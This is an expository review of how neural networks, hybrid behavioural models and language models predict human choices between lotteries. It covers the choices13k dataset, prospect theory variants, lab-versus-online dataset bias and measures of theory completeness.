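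No model could predict every majority, because a small sample often gets the majority wrong. If 55% of the population prefers a lottery, most people in a group of 16 will choose the other option about a quarter of the time. Counting correctly predicted majorities also ignores how far off each prediction is. A prediction of 51% where 49% chose the lottery counts as a miss, while a prediction of 95% where 55% chose it counts as a success.

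The results of Hong and colleagues give a sense of the size of the errors. They had a computer search for short formulas that predict the choices in choices13k, by repeatedly altering and recombining candidates, and a language model suggested further changes. These are some of the formulas that offered the best trade-off between accuracy and length:

| Formula | Prediction error (MSE) | Majority choices predicted |
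|---|---|---|
| The same share for every problem | 0.0488 | 50.4% |
| Expected value | 0.0256 | 77.2% |
| Expected utility with a power function | 0.0221 | 81.3% |
| Separable weighting, with power functions for both curves | 0.0208 | 82.0% |
| Separable weighting, with Prelec's two-parameter curve | 0.0200 | 82.4% |
| Two sets of curves, depending on which lottery looks better | 0.0190 | 81.1% |

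The formula with Prelec's curve predicts as many majority choices as neural PT, so letting a network learn any weighting function added little to Prelec's formula. Hong and colleagues describe such formulas as rediscoveries of classic theories, but this is weak evidence for the theories because a language model's training data will have included them. The formulas also have separate constants for the first and second lottery, which neither theory allows. Because the second lottery is often more complicated, these constants may partly measure how people react to complexity.

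Bourgin and colleagues had already reported an error of about 0.009 for their best unrestricted network on choices13k. The comparison with the table is rough because their test problems also included ones with hidden probabilities, but it suggests that moving from expected value to expected utility and then to separable weighting closes only about a third of the gap in error between expected value and the network. Other models may not be able to improve much on the network. If the online participants differed from one another as much as those in the 2018 competition, chance variation in groups of 16 would by itself add about 0.008 to any model's error.

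Neural EU overtook the classic utility formulas only after training on about a quarter of the problems, or some 2,500, and neural PT overtook the classic versions of prospect theory after about a fifth. With only a few hundred problems, theories devised by people predicted better. BEAST, the sampling model from the competitions, predicted best of all on small training sets but fell behind the context-dependent network on larger ones. Plonsky and colleagues later reported that BEAST-GB, a hybrid that builds on BEAST and won the 2018 competition, outperforms deep learning models on large datasets.

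Peterson and colleagues also fitted 21 other well-known theories, and none did better than prospect theory. Several of these let one lottery affect the value of the other. Including context dependence was therefore not enough to outperform prospect theory, and the forms theorists had proposed did not match the pattern in the data. The main results held in a second dataset of 1,000 problems with new participants.

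### The learned curves

The utility function that neural EU learned resembles the textbook one. It flattens as payoffs grow and is asymmetric between losses and gains. This is better evidence for that shape than a fitted power function would be, because the network could have learned almost any shape, while a power function's form is assumed in advance. The curve also shows that participants did not simply try to maximize their bonus, since that would have made it flat for losses.

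The learned weighting function overweights medium to low probabilities, but by much less than in classic applications of prospect theory. Peterson and colleagues attribute this partly to the wider range of problems. The 2018 competition data support this explanation, because the best weighting curve on those mostly random problems was also nearly straight. Experimenters who want to study probability weighting choose problems in which it should change the answer, such as a choice between a tiny chance of a large prize and its expected value for certain. In randomly generated problems, probability weighting often doesn't change which lottery looks better.

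Feedback is another likely reason. Most of the problems came with feedback, which had also made a rare large payoff less attractive in the 2015 competition. A weighting function learned mostly from such choices reflects both how people respond to stated probabilities and how they respond to outcomes they have just seen. The 1992 students valued lotteries without seeing any outcomes.

A single curve is also a compromise if people weight probabilities strongly in some problems and hardly at all in others. If the 1992 curve applied in a quarter of problems and a straight line in the rest, the average curve would give a 1% chance a weight of about 0.02, although nobody would use that curve in any problem.

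### Cumulative against separable weighting

Neural CPT predicted choices better than neural PT when trained on small datasets, about the size of the largest earlier experiments, but slightly worse when trained on large ones. Peterson and colleagues think this explains the popularity of cumulative prospect theory, since earlier researchers could compare the two theories only on small datasets.

Neural CPT leads neural PT when there is little data, even though it has three curves to learn and neural PT has only two. Its extra restrictions, such as its respect for stochastic dominance, probably explain the lead. With little data, the learned curves are full of errors, and the restrictions keep those errors from producing absurd valuations. With more data, the network can learn sensible curves without that help, and anything the restrictions get wrong then makes its predictions worse.

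Neural CPT is less accurate than neural PT, and differs from it in ranking payoffs and in having separate curves for gains and losses. The lower accuracy must come from the cumulative rule. A cumulative model with one shared curve is a special case of neural CPT, so with plenty of data it should do no better than neural CPT and would also do worse than neural PT. Separate curves may help, but not enough to make up for the cumulative rule. None of the models in the hierarchy combines separable weighting with two curves, so the results do not show how much the distinction between w+ and w− improves accuracy.

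Neural PT's narrow margin over neural CPT agrees with Bernheim and Sprenger's finding that a payoff's rank makes no difference, but it is much weaker evidence. The two rules give nearly the same values when the weighting function is nearly straight, as it was here. For the lottery with a 10% chance of $100 and a 40% chance of $50, the two certainty equivalents differ by about $7 with the 1992 curves, but by only $1.70 ($27.90 and $29.60) if γ is 0.9 instead of 0.61. Differences this small are hard to detect in choices, so we can infer little from the narrow margin about how people would treat lotteries for which the rules differ widely. Some of the margin could also come from people choosing dominated lotteries, which neural PT can account for and neural CPT cannot.

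### Where the gain from context comes from

The context-dependent network predicts choices best, but it is the hardest to interpret because it has no separate utility and weighting curves. Peterson and colleagues therefore examined the model classes between neural PT and this network, in which the curves depend on other parts of the problem.

| The utility of a payoff may depend on | The weight of a probability may depend on | Effect on predictions |
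|---|---|---|
| the other payoffs in the same lottery | nothing else | marginal improvement, still worse than the value-based network |
| all payoffs in both lotteries | nothing else | marked improvement |
| all payoffs in both lotteries | all probabilities in both lotteries | marginal further improvement |
| everything in the problem | everything in the problem | no further improvement |

The model in the second row accounts for most of the gain. How much $50 is worth to someone seems to depend on what the other lottery could pay. Probabilities matter much less as context. The model in the last row includes all the others as special cases, so with unlimited data it should do at least as well as any of them. Peterson and colleagues think it fell short because it has about twice as many parameters as the context-dependent network.

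Two kinds of problems stood out among those where the context-dependent network most improved on the simpler theories. In the first, likely losses compete with high uncertainty. In the second, every payoff in one lottery is better than every payoff in the other, which is an extreme form of dominance.

Any model that values each lottery separately has difficulty with dominated lotteries. Let lottery A be an even chance of 12 or 8, B an even chance of 7 or 3, and C a 10% chance of 50 and otherwise nothing. Suppose that 95% of people choose A over B, because B is obviously worse, and 70% choose A over C. Under the logit rule, the odds of choosing C over B are the odds of A over B (19 to 1) divided by the odds of A over C (about 2.3 to 1). That gives about 8 to 1, so the model predicts that 89% of people choose C over B. But B and C have the same expected value, and cautious people would prefer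 B. The model must either make this bad prediction or predict that fewer than 95% choose A over B.

This could happen because B becomes less attractive next to A, or because B's value stays the same and people make fewer mistakes when the comparison is easy. The context-dependent network drops both the assumption that each lottery's value is independent of the other lottery and the assumption that the same difference in value always produces the same choice shares. Its advantage over the value-based network is therefore an upper limit on how much lotteries change each other's value, since some of it may come from variation in how hard the problems are.

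### The mixture of theories

Peterson and colleagues used these clues to design a new model by hand, which they call the mixture of theories. They hypothesized that people use different strategies for different problems, and that the classic theories could serve as those strategies. The model predicts a choice in four steps.

1. Check whether one lottery dominates the other. If so, ignore the values and predict a fixed share for the dominated lottery. This share is the same for every such problem, and the model learns it from the data.
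2. Otherwise, feed the payoffs and probabilities of both lotteries into two small networks. One returns a number m between 0 and 1, and the other returns a number k between 0 and 1.
3. Blend two utility functions in the proportion m, and two weighting functions in the proportion k.
4. Value each lottery with the blended curves, and turn the difference into a share with the logit rule.

In a formula, the value of lottery A is

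V(A) = Σ [m u₁(xᵢ) + (1 − m) u₂(xᵢ)] × [k w₁(pᵢ) + (1 − k) w₂(pᵢ)].

Gradient descent fits the four curves and the two networks together, with no preset curve shapes or assignment of problems to curves. The learned curves are still easy to recognise. One utility function is symmetric around zero, and the other is steeper for losses. One weighting function is a straight line, and the other overweights low probabilities in a way closer to the classic effect. The symmetric utility function and the straight-line weighting function together give expected utility, and the other two give something close to prospect theory.

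For example, suppose u₁ is the amount of money, u₂ is the same but with losses doubled, and the weighting function leaves probabilities unchanged. The choice is between nothing for sure and an even chance of winning 50 or losing 40. The gamble is worth 25 − 20 = 5 under u₁ alone (m = 1) and 25 − 40 = −15 under u₂ alone (m = 0). If the sensitivity θ is 0.1, the predicted share choosing the gamble is 62% with m = 1, 38% with m = 0.5 and 18% with m = 0. The curves stay the same across problems, but the predicted share for this gamble can be anywhere from 18% to 62%, depending on m.

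The mixture of theories predicted 84.15% of majority choices, and the context-dependent network predicted 84.81%. The mixture had slightly lower prediction error, though, and reached a low error with fewer training problems. It is a special case of the models in which both curves can depend on everything in the problem, but it predicts better than they do because it is limited to two curves of each kind.

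Most of the context effect came from changing the utility function from problem to problem. The highest payoff, the lowest payoff and how widely the payoffs varied best predicted which utility function the model used. The lowest payoff and the number of losses best predicted which weighting function it used. A version whose two networks received only the payoffs, not the probabilities, did about as well as the full one. Peterson and colleagues also mapped the problems by the internal activity of the context-dependent network. The problems assigned to the loss-averse utility function, the curved weighting function and the rule for dominated lotteries formed distinct clusters, which suggests that two quite different models picked up the same structure in the data.

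The model's curves are readable, but the networks that set m and k are as opaque as any other network. The lists of predictors describe roughly when each curve applies, but they do not give a rule that someone could test on a new problem. The rule for dominated lotteries is also crude, because a single share cannot be right for every kind of dominance. In Birnbaum's problems, where the payoffs of the two lotteries overlap, most people chose the dominated one.

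All the results so far concern group averages. To predict individuals, Peterson and colleagues started with the mixture of theories fitted to everyone and adjusted its parameters slightly for each participant. The average error on choices held back from the adjustment was 0.058. The best conventional version of prospect theory, adjusted the same way, had an error of 0.063, about 9% more. Both errors are far larger than those for group shares because one person's few answers vary much more than an average over many people. The mixture's advantage is moderate and it has far more parameters, but the result shows that its gain is not just a product of averaging over people with different tastes.

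### Theories and mental processes

In a summary on the NOMIS Foundation's page *Machine-generated theories of human decision-making*, the psychologists Sudeep Bhatia and Lisheng He write that theory generation "can be outsourced to powerful machine-learning algorithms". This overstates how automatic the work was. Gradient descent found the curves and learned when to use them, but the researchers chose the hierarchy, examined the errors, guessed that people switch strategies, and decided to treat dominated lotteries separately. Peterson and colleagues, more cautiously, write that human ingenuity will still be needed to turn their description into an account of how people ought to choose or how they actually reach a decision.

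Choice shares cannot provide that account. In the example above, the predicted share of 38% came from everyone using an equal blend of the two utility functions. The share would also be 38% if 44% of people used u₁ and the rest used u₂, or if each person switched between the two functions from one trial to the next. The model's equations fit all three cases equally well, although the cases involve different mental processes.

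Repeated choices by the same person could rule out some of these possibilities. If everyone blended the curves, each person would take the gamble about 38% of the time. If there were two fixed groups, one would take it 62% of the time and the other 18%. But repeated choices could not show that anyone multiplies a utility by a weight, because BEAST doesn't do this and still produces choice shares that look like probability weighting.

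## Whether the learned models predict other people and other lotteries

Peterson and colleagues trained and tested their networks on choices by online workers. They also collected choices on 1,000 additional problems from new participants, who also worked online, through the site Prolific. A model that has learned something general about risky choice should also predict choices made in a laboratory.

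### Moving a model between the laboratory and the web

Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, trained some models on data from the 2015 competition, whose participants were students at two Israeli universities, and others on choices13k. They measured each model's error on test problems from both datasets.

| Model | Training data | Error on laboratory problems | Error on online problems |
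|---|---|---|---|
| Network pre-trained on BEAST | laboratory | 0.0053 | 0.0277 |
| BEAST | laboratory | 0.0098 | 0.0253 |
| Random forest with psychological features | laboratory | 0.0110 | 0.0176 |
| Network pre-trained on BEAST | online | 0.0138 | 0.0100 |
| Random forest with psychological features | online | 0.0144 | 0.0103 |
| Context-dependent network of 2021 | online | 0.0201 | 0.0133 |

The best laboratory model's error was about five times as large online as in the laboratory. At 0.0277, it was slightly higher than the 0.0256 of the expected-value formula fitted to choices13k, although that formula did not have to cover problems with hidden probabilities. If chance variation in groups of 16 people adds about 0.008 to any model's error, the laboratory network typically missed the true online share by about 14 percentage points, and the same network trained on online data missed it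 by four or five.

The laboratory training set had only 90 problems, so this failure alone might reflect a shortage of data. That is a weaker explanation for the opposite failure, in which networks trained on online workers' choices in more than 11,000 problems predicted the laboratory choices worse than BEAST did with parameters fitted to 90. Some of the gap may come from differences in procedure, since students chose 25 times in each problem and online workers only ten.

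Few problems appear in both datasets, so Thomas and colleagues could not compare the two groups' choices directly. They had the laboratory network and an online network predict choices on the same 14,568 problems from choices13k, then looked for problem features that explained the differences between the predictions. In a linear regression, the payoffs and probabilities alone explained only 12% of the variation in these differences. Adding simple summaries, such as the difference in expected value, raised this to 49%, and adding features from psychological research raised it to 58%.

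The most informative features all measure how much better one lottery is than the other, and the online network favoured the better lottery less strongly. This is clearest in problems where one lottery dominates the other, which make up 16% of choices13k. In 95% of such problems, the share choosing the dominating lottery was between 84% and 100% in the laboratory, and between 62% and 97% online.

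### Guessing as an explanation

Thomas and colleagues proposed that the online workers have much the same preferences as the students but choose more noisily. They started with the laboratory network's predicted share p and changed it in two steps. The first step shrinks its log odds:

ln[p′/(1 − p′)] = 0.62 × ln[p/(1 − p)]

The second step assumes that 27.6% of the workers guess, so that half of them pick each lottery:

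predicted online share = 0.276 × 0.5 + 0.724 × p′

When 95% of people choose a lottery in the laboratory, the predicted share online is 76%. Laboratory shares of 80% and 60% give predictions of 65% and 55%. The predicted share cannot exceed 86%, because half of the people who guess pick the other lottery.

Thomas and colleagues estimated these two numbers from the online training problems. Using them reduced the laboratory network's error from 0.0269 to 0.0149 on those problems and from 0.0277 to 0.0153 on the online test problems. The reduction on the test problems closes about 70% of the gap to the best network trained online. The same change raised the error on laboratory problems from 0.0053 to 0.0143, as one would expect if the extra noise is specific to the online data.

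Noise is a plausible explanation, because a worker gained only about 2.5 cents by choosing carefully throughout a typical problem, and the exclusion rule missed people who pressed buttons at random. But the data contain only the share of people choosing each lottery, and those shares would look the same whether 27.6% of workers always guessed or every worker guessed on 27.6% of trials. Laboratory behaviour is not automatically the standard either. Thomas and colleagues cite research in which laboratory participants often failed to follow instructions and online workers did better on a similar attention check.

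### Which of the 2021 conclusions survive

The shrinking of the log odds casts little doubt on the curves that Peterson and colleagues learned. Under the logit choice rule, the log odds of choosing A are θ[V(A) − V(B)], so multiplying them by 0.62 is the same as lowering the sensitivity θ by 38% and leaving the utility and weighting functions unchanged.

Guessing is a bigger problem because it can look like context dependence. Suppose that each lottery has a fixed value, and that attentive people choose A over B with odds of 9 to 1 and B over C with the same odds. The logit rule then gives odds of 81 to 1 for A over C. If 27.6% of participants guess, the observed shares are 79% for both A over B and B over C, and 85% for A over C. A value-based network that fits the first two shares must predict 93% for the third. A context-dependent network can fit all three, even though no lottery's value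 depends on context. Some of the gain that Peterson and colleagues attributed to context may therefore come from inattentive workers, especially in problems where one lottery is obviously better.

The mixture of theories has a similar weakness because it learned one fixed share for all dominated lotteries. Thomas and colleagues point out that this share describes noisy online choices and may not hold elsewhere. They also dispute that the networks automatically discovered a general theory of risky choice.

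The comparison between classes of models still holds as a description of choices13k, because Peterson and colleagues tested every class on problems it had not seen. The small benefit from a learned weighting function also agrees with laboratory data, since the cumulative theory's best weighting curve in the 2018 competition was nearly straight. Laboratory data support context dependence too, since BEAST, in which a lottery's value depends on the alternative, had about half the cumulative theory's error in that competition. The specific pattern that the mixture of theories learned, such as which payoffs make people switch to a loss-averse utility function, remains untested. Thomas and colleagues did not transfer the mixture, neural PT or neural CPT between datasets, and they leave open whether such restricted models would transfer better than the unrestricted network.

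Bourgin and Peterson helped Thomas and colleagues rebuild the original networks. A year later, four of the 2021 study's five authors helped write a paper that also argues against relying on large networks alone.

### BEAST-GB, a behavioural model inside a machine-learning model

*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025) presents BEAST-GB, the model that won the 2018 competition. BEAST-GB predicts a choice share in three steps.

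1. Run BEAST on the choice problem and record the share it predicts.
2. Calculate the 13 features, introduced earlier, that express the tendencies in BEAST separately.
3. Give the predicted share, the 13 features and further numbers describing the problem (38 inputs in all) to gradient-boosted trees.

A decision tree predicts a number by applying a series of yes-or-no tests to the inputs. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that remain after the earlier ones. The trees can start from BEAST's prediction and learn only to correct its errors, which takes much less data than learning from scratch how people choose.

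Behavioural inputs mattered in the 2018 competition, which had 210 training problems. Only one of the 20 submissions used no behavioural theory, and it came 16th. It predicted about as well as the average choices of 15 observed people, compared with about 24 for the winner, BEAST-GB. But the figure for the runner-up, a purely behavioural model based on BEAST, was about 23, and 14 submissions did not differ significantly from the winner.

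Plonsky and colleagues also tried different theories as the input. For problems with stated probabilities and no feedback, they gave a random forest each theory's predictions along with the numbers that define the problem. The forest's error was 0.0092 with BEAST's predictions, compared with 0.0100 for BEAST alone, and 0.0190 with those of cumulative prospect theory, compared with 0.0198 for that theory alone. Theories that did badly on their own gained much more. For example, the error of cumulative prospect theory without a logit rule fell from 0.1406 to 0.0232. That version predicts that either everyone or no one will choose a lottery, but a tree can learn that when it predicts everyone, about two thirds usually do. A theory is useful as an input if it separates the problems well, even when its numbers are badly off.

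Plonsky and colleagues argue that BEAST's mechanisms can explain most of what the hybrid predicts, because the two models' predictions have a correlation of 0.963. This is true where the predictions agree. But the hybrid is more accurate than BEAST only where they differ, and the explanation for those differences has to come from the hybrid's hundreds of small trees.

The 2025 paper extends the test to two large datasets, on which BEAST-GB predicted choices more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data and than dozens of behavioural models. It also predicted choices in experiments it was not trained on better than "direct empirical generalization", which uses people's choices in one experiment as the forecast for another. A model can do better because the choice shares in a single experiment reflect chance variation and the peculiarities of that experiment, while a model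 trained on many problems averages over both.

Thomas and colleagues did not test BEAST-GB, but their results for a random forest with similar hand-built features support the same conclusion. After training on the 90 laboratory problems, the forest had an error of 0.0176 online, against 0.0277 for the network. After training on the online data, the two were about equally accurate in the laboratory (0.0144 and 0.0138). The behavioural features helped the forest generalise when training data were scarce, but did not correct for the noise in the online choices.

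### How much of the predictable variation a theory captures

Prediction errors from different experiments are hard to compare, because people disagree more about some lotteries than about others. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, proposed a scale that allows for this:

completeness = (error of a simple baseline − error of the theory) / (error of the baseline − lowest possible error)

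A model that uses only the lottery to make predictions cannot reach zero error when people value the same lottery differently, because it makes the same prediction for all of them. Suppose that predicting expected value gives a squared error of 100, predicting the average answer to each lottery gives 60, and a theory gives 62. The theory reduces the error by 38 out of a possible 40, so its completeness is 95%.

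*How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, 2020) reports this figure for cumulative prospect theory, with three parameters fitted to the certainty equivalents that 179 students in Zurich gave for 25 lotteries. The theory can fit almost any pattern that respects dominance, so a high completeness score is weaker evidence for it than it appears, and the paper also measures restrictiveness. To measure restrictiveness, it generates random valuation rules that satisfy basic requirements such as dominance, and fits the theory to each. A theory that fits these rules well has low restrictiveness, since it would have seemed successful whatever people did. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) reports that a two-parameter version of the theory is almost as complete on the Zurich data as the full version and much more restrictive.

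Prospect theory's 95% completeness on the Zurich data does not carry over to choices between lotteries in general. On choices13k, the error is about 0.0256 for expected value, 0.0200 for separable weighting with Prelec's curve and 0.0094 for the best network, which puts prospect theory's completeness at only about 35%. The comparison is rough because the test problems differ, but the gap is too large to come from that alone. The Zurich students valued one lottery at a time, so no other lottery could affect its value, and each lottery had only two payoffs. With two gains, the cumulative and separable theories can give identical values, so the Zurich result is no evidence for rank dependence.

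### Predicting a new group with parameters from the literature

Completeness in this form still allows a theory's parameters to be adjusted to the people it predicts. Einsiedler (2026), in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories*, tested how well a theory predicts without that adjustment. She described each theory by its formula and the range of parameter values considered plausible in the literature, taken from the meta-analysis by Imai and colleagues. She then drew parameters at random from this range, used them to predict the Zurich students' valuations, and averaged the errors over the draws.

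Cumulative prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it has when fitted to the same students, so about a third of that completeness came from fitting its parameters to them. Expected utility kept 85% of its own completeness, and disappointment aversion, a theory in which payoffs below a lottery's certainty equivalent count for more, kept 3%. These figures slightly understate how well the literature can predict. Squared error penalizes scattered guesses, so averaging the predictions from many draws would do at least as well as a typical single draw.

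Einsiedler's results also qualify the charge that the theory can fit anything. The formulas alone exclude little behaviour, but the parameter values researchers use exclude most of what the formulas allow. Once she included those values, none of the three theories was better than cumulative prospect theory on either completeness or restrictiveness. The published parameters were less suitable for losses than for gains.

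### Learned curves in 30 countries

The experiments on learned curves described so far used the share of people who chose a lottery. In *On the Comparative Performance of Machine Learning and Economic Models*, Nagata (2025) instead trained neural versions of the theory on certainty equivalents from 2,939 students in 30 countries, each of whom valued 28 two-payoff lotteries.

Predicting a certainty equivalent takes the extra step of finding the sure amount whose utility equals the lottery's value, which requires inverting the utility function. Nagata trained a separate network to compute the inverse and added a penalty whenever converting an amount to utility and back did not return the original amount.

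| Model | Squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 19.85 | 0 |
| One learned weighting curve, learned utility | 16.62 | 0.64 |
| Cumulative prospect theory with Prelec's formula and straight-line utility | 15.87 | 0.78 |
| Unrestricted network | 15.81 | 0.80 |
| Neural CPT | 15.62 | 0.84 |
| Tree-based models | 14.81 | 1 |

Networks that learned the curves did only slightly better than the formula. The learned utility function was close to two straight lines that meet at zero, with losses counting about twice as much as gains (the fitted formula gave λ = 1.96). This result is more conventional than the one from choices13k. The participants valued lotteries using a list of sure amounts, a method that tends to produce straight utility and a strongly bent weighting function.

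Neural CPT's error was 6% lower than that of the model with one weighting curve. Using separate curves for gains and losses should not make that much difference, because the two fitted formulas are almost the same, giving a 50% chance a weight of 0.49 for gains and 0.48 for losses. The single mixed lottery, which the two models treat differently, or the randomness of training may explain part of the gap.

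Every stated chance in Nagata's data was a multiple of one eighth, from 12.5% to 87.5%, so the data cannot show how well the models predict choices at extreme probabilities. There was also no test on new lotteries. Nagata split the answers at random, so the same 28 lotteries should appear in both the training and the test data. A tree can then store the average answer to each lottery, which would explain why three different tree methods had exactly the same error. The trees' completeness of 1 therefore does not show that they would predict new lotteries well.

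Differences between people mattered more than the choice of curve. Giving the unrestricted network each person's identity cut its error from 15.81 to 10.28. Identity helps predict choices only for people whose other answers are already in the data.

### Letting a network look for a theory's weak points

A network that predicts better than a theory must have learned something the theory misses, but the network's parameters don't show what. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) turns what the network has learned into choice problems that a researcher can read, like the ones Allais wrote by hand. It tests expected utility using a network trained on the nearly 10,000 problems from the 2021 study.

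Their main procedure is a contest between two algorithms.

1. One algorithm proposes a small set of choice problems, and the network predicts how people would answer them.
2. The other looks for the utility function that comes closest to reproducing those answers.
3. The first algorithm adjusts the payoffs and probabilities so that even the best utility function fits worse, and the process repeats.

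If no utility function can reproduce the predicted answers, the set of problems is an anomaly for expected utility. A second procedure starts from one problem and searches for a nearby one where expected utility requires the same choice but the network predicts a different one. The 1979 problems have this form, because under expected utility, dividing both chances by four should not change which lottery a person prefers.

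Mullainathan and Rambachan first tested the method on choices simulated with cumulative prospect theory, and it recovered the known violations of expected utility. Applied to the network trained on human choices, it again found versions of Allais's paradox and the common-ratio effect. It also produced several kinds of anomaly that they could not find in the literature and that are not variations on those two. A familiar interpretation of the new anomalies is that people react more strongly to a change in probability from 1% to 10% than to one from 41% to 50%.

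This is consistent with the nearly straight weighting function that Peterson and colleagues learned from the same data, because that function averages over random problems, while the algorithm searches for the few in which the response matters.

Mullainathan and Rambachan then recruited new participants and paid them according to their choices in the generated problems. These people violated expected utility about as often as people do in the classic problems. This is a stricter test than predicting more choices from choices13k, because both the participants and the problems were new. But some of the violations will be mistakes. In the earlier calculation for the 1979 problems, noise alone made a third of people switch in the direction that looks like a common-ratio effect. Mullainathan and Rambachan call their experimental results preliminary.

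Their procedure works for any theory that restricts how people may choose, so researchers could also use it to look for violations of cumulative prospect theory. The problems it generated would be more informative about the learned models than further violations of expected utility, which cumulative prospect theory already allows.

### Language models fitted to lottery choices

Large language models can also be trained to predict choices. The best-known example is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues published in 2025. They further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments (Pirolli and colleagues, 2025, *Not Even Wrong*). The experiments include choices13k and the 2018 competition.

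In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people left out of its training data better than specialised models did. For choices13k, this tests how well it predicts new people's choices, but hardly tests it on new lotteries. About 16 people answered each problem, so nearly every problem a left-out person faced also appears in the training data with other people's answers.

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, held back whole problems instead. They trained a much smaller language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, on 13,102 problems from choices13k and tested it on 1,462 others. The model read each problem in words and had to state what percentage of people would choose each lottery. Two of the three training methods they compared, one of them copied from Centaur, teach the model to write the correct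 percentages directly.

In the third, called reinforcement learning, the model writes out its reasoning before giving a prediction, and receives a reward that depends on how close the prediction is:

reward = 1 − |predicted share − observed share|

If 71% of people chose a lottery and the model predicts 60%, the reward is 0.89. Training makes answers with higher rewards more likely.

| Model | Prediction error (MSE) |
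|---|---|
| Mixture of theories (2021) | 0.0113 |
| Language model, standard training | 0.0144 |
| Language model, reinforcement learning | 0.0148 |
| Language model, Centaur-style training | 0.0155 |
| Neural PT (2021) | 0.0204 |

The three language models did not differ significantly. They predicted better than neural PT but worse than the mixture of theories, a far smaller model built for this task. The 2021 errors come from a set of problems without hidden probabilities, so the comparison is only approximate. The Centaur-style model has a tenth of Centaur's parameters and was trained on far less varied data.

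Reinforcement learning is attractive mainly because the model's written reasoning might explain in plain words why people choose as they do. The most common steps in the reasoning were calculating expected values and referring to risk aversion, each making up roughly 30% of it. Loss aversion and the appeal of certainty also appeared regularly, and probability weighting only occasionally. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choice shares with those of a simulated person who always picks the higher expected value, the reasoning shifted towards expected value, so it responds to the data. A smaller language model trained in the same way did not learn to calculate expected values, and its predictions were worse.

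The language model's reasoning is weak evidence about how people choose. Its training text covered loss aversion and risk aversion before it was trained on any choices, so it may repeat textbook explanations that happen to accompany good predictions. Zhu and colleagues doubt that this kind of training can produce a new theory, and suggest that a language model from before 1979 would probably not have arrived at prospect theory. They also tested their models only on choices13k, so the models may have learned the online workers' noise along with their preferences. Pirolli and colleagues argue more broadly that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition, because matching what people do does not explain the processes behind it.

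### Risks that nobody writes out as lotteries

One clear advantage of language models over learned curves is that they don't need numbers as input. A weighting function cannot be applied to a lottery described only in words, because there is no stated probability to transform. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) describes language models trained on choices between such lotteries. Some of these models first learned from 20,000 numerical problems with BEAST's predictions as the answers.

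The numbers in a problem are not enough to predict choices either. Hong and colleagues asked 2,640 people online to act as a supplier who can offer a promotion to one of two customers. In one problem, the promotion would raise customer A's chance of buying from 10% to 11%, or customer B's from 5% to 10%. Each option amounts to a lottery over zero, one or two sales. The chance of no sale, for example, is 84.5% with the promotion for A and 81% with the promotion for B. Only half of the participants saw these probabilities.

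Both groups tended to choose the larger increase. When the increases were equal, they tended to choose the customer who was already more likely to buy, which leaves the expected number of sales unchanged and makes the total less variable. But displaying the lotteries changed many choices, without raising their expected value on average.

Prospect theory, applied to the lotteries over total sales, predicted choices well even in the group that never saw those lotteries. Hong and colleagues consider it an implausible account of that group, who would have had to work out the probabilities in their heads before weighting them. Short formulas based on the increase and on the customer's chance after the promotion described this group's choices without assuming any such calculation. Adding a prospect-theory valuation to the same formula explained how choices differed in the group that saw the lotteries.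 People seem to have valued the options as lotteries only when the screen presented them that way, as nearly every dataset used to train the learned models does.
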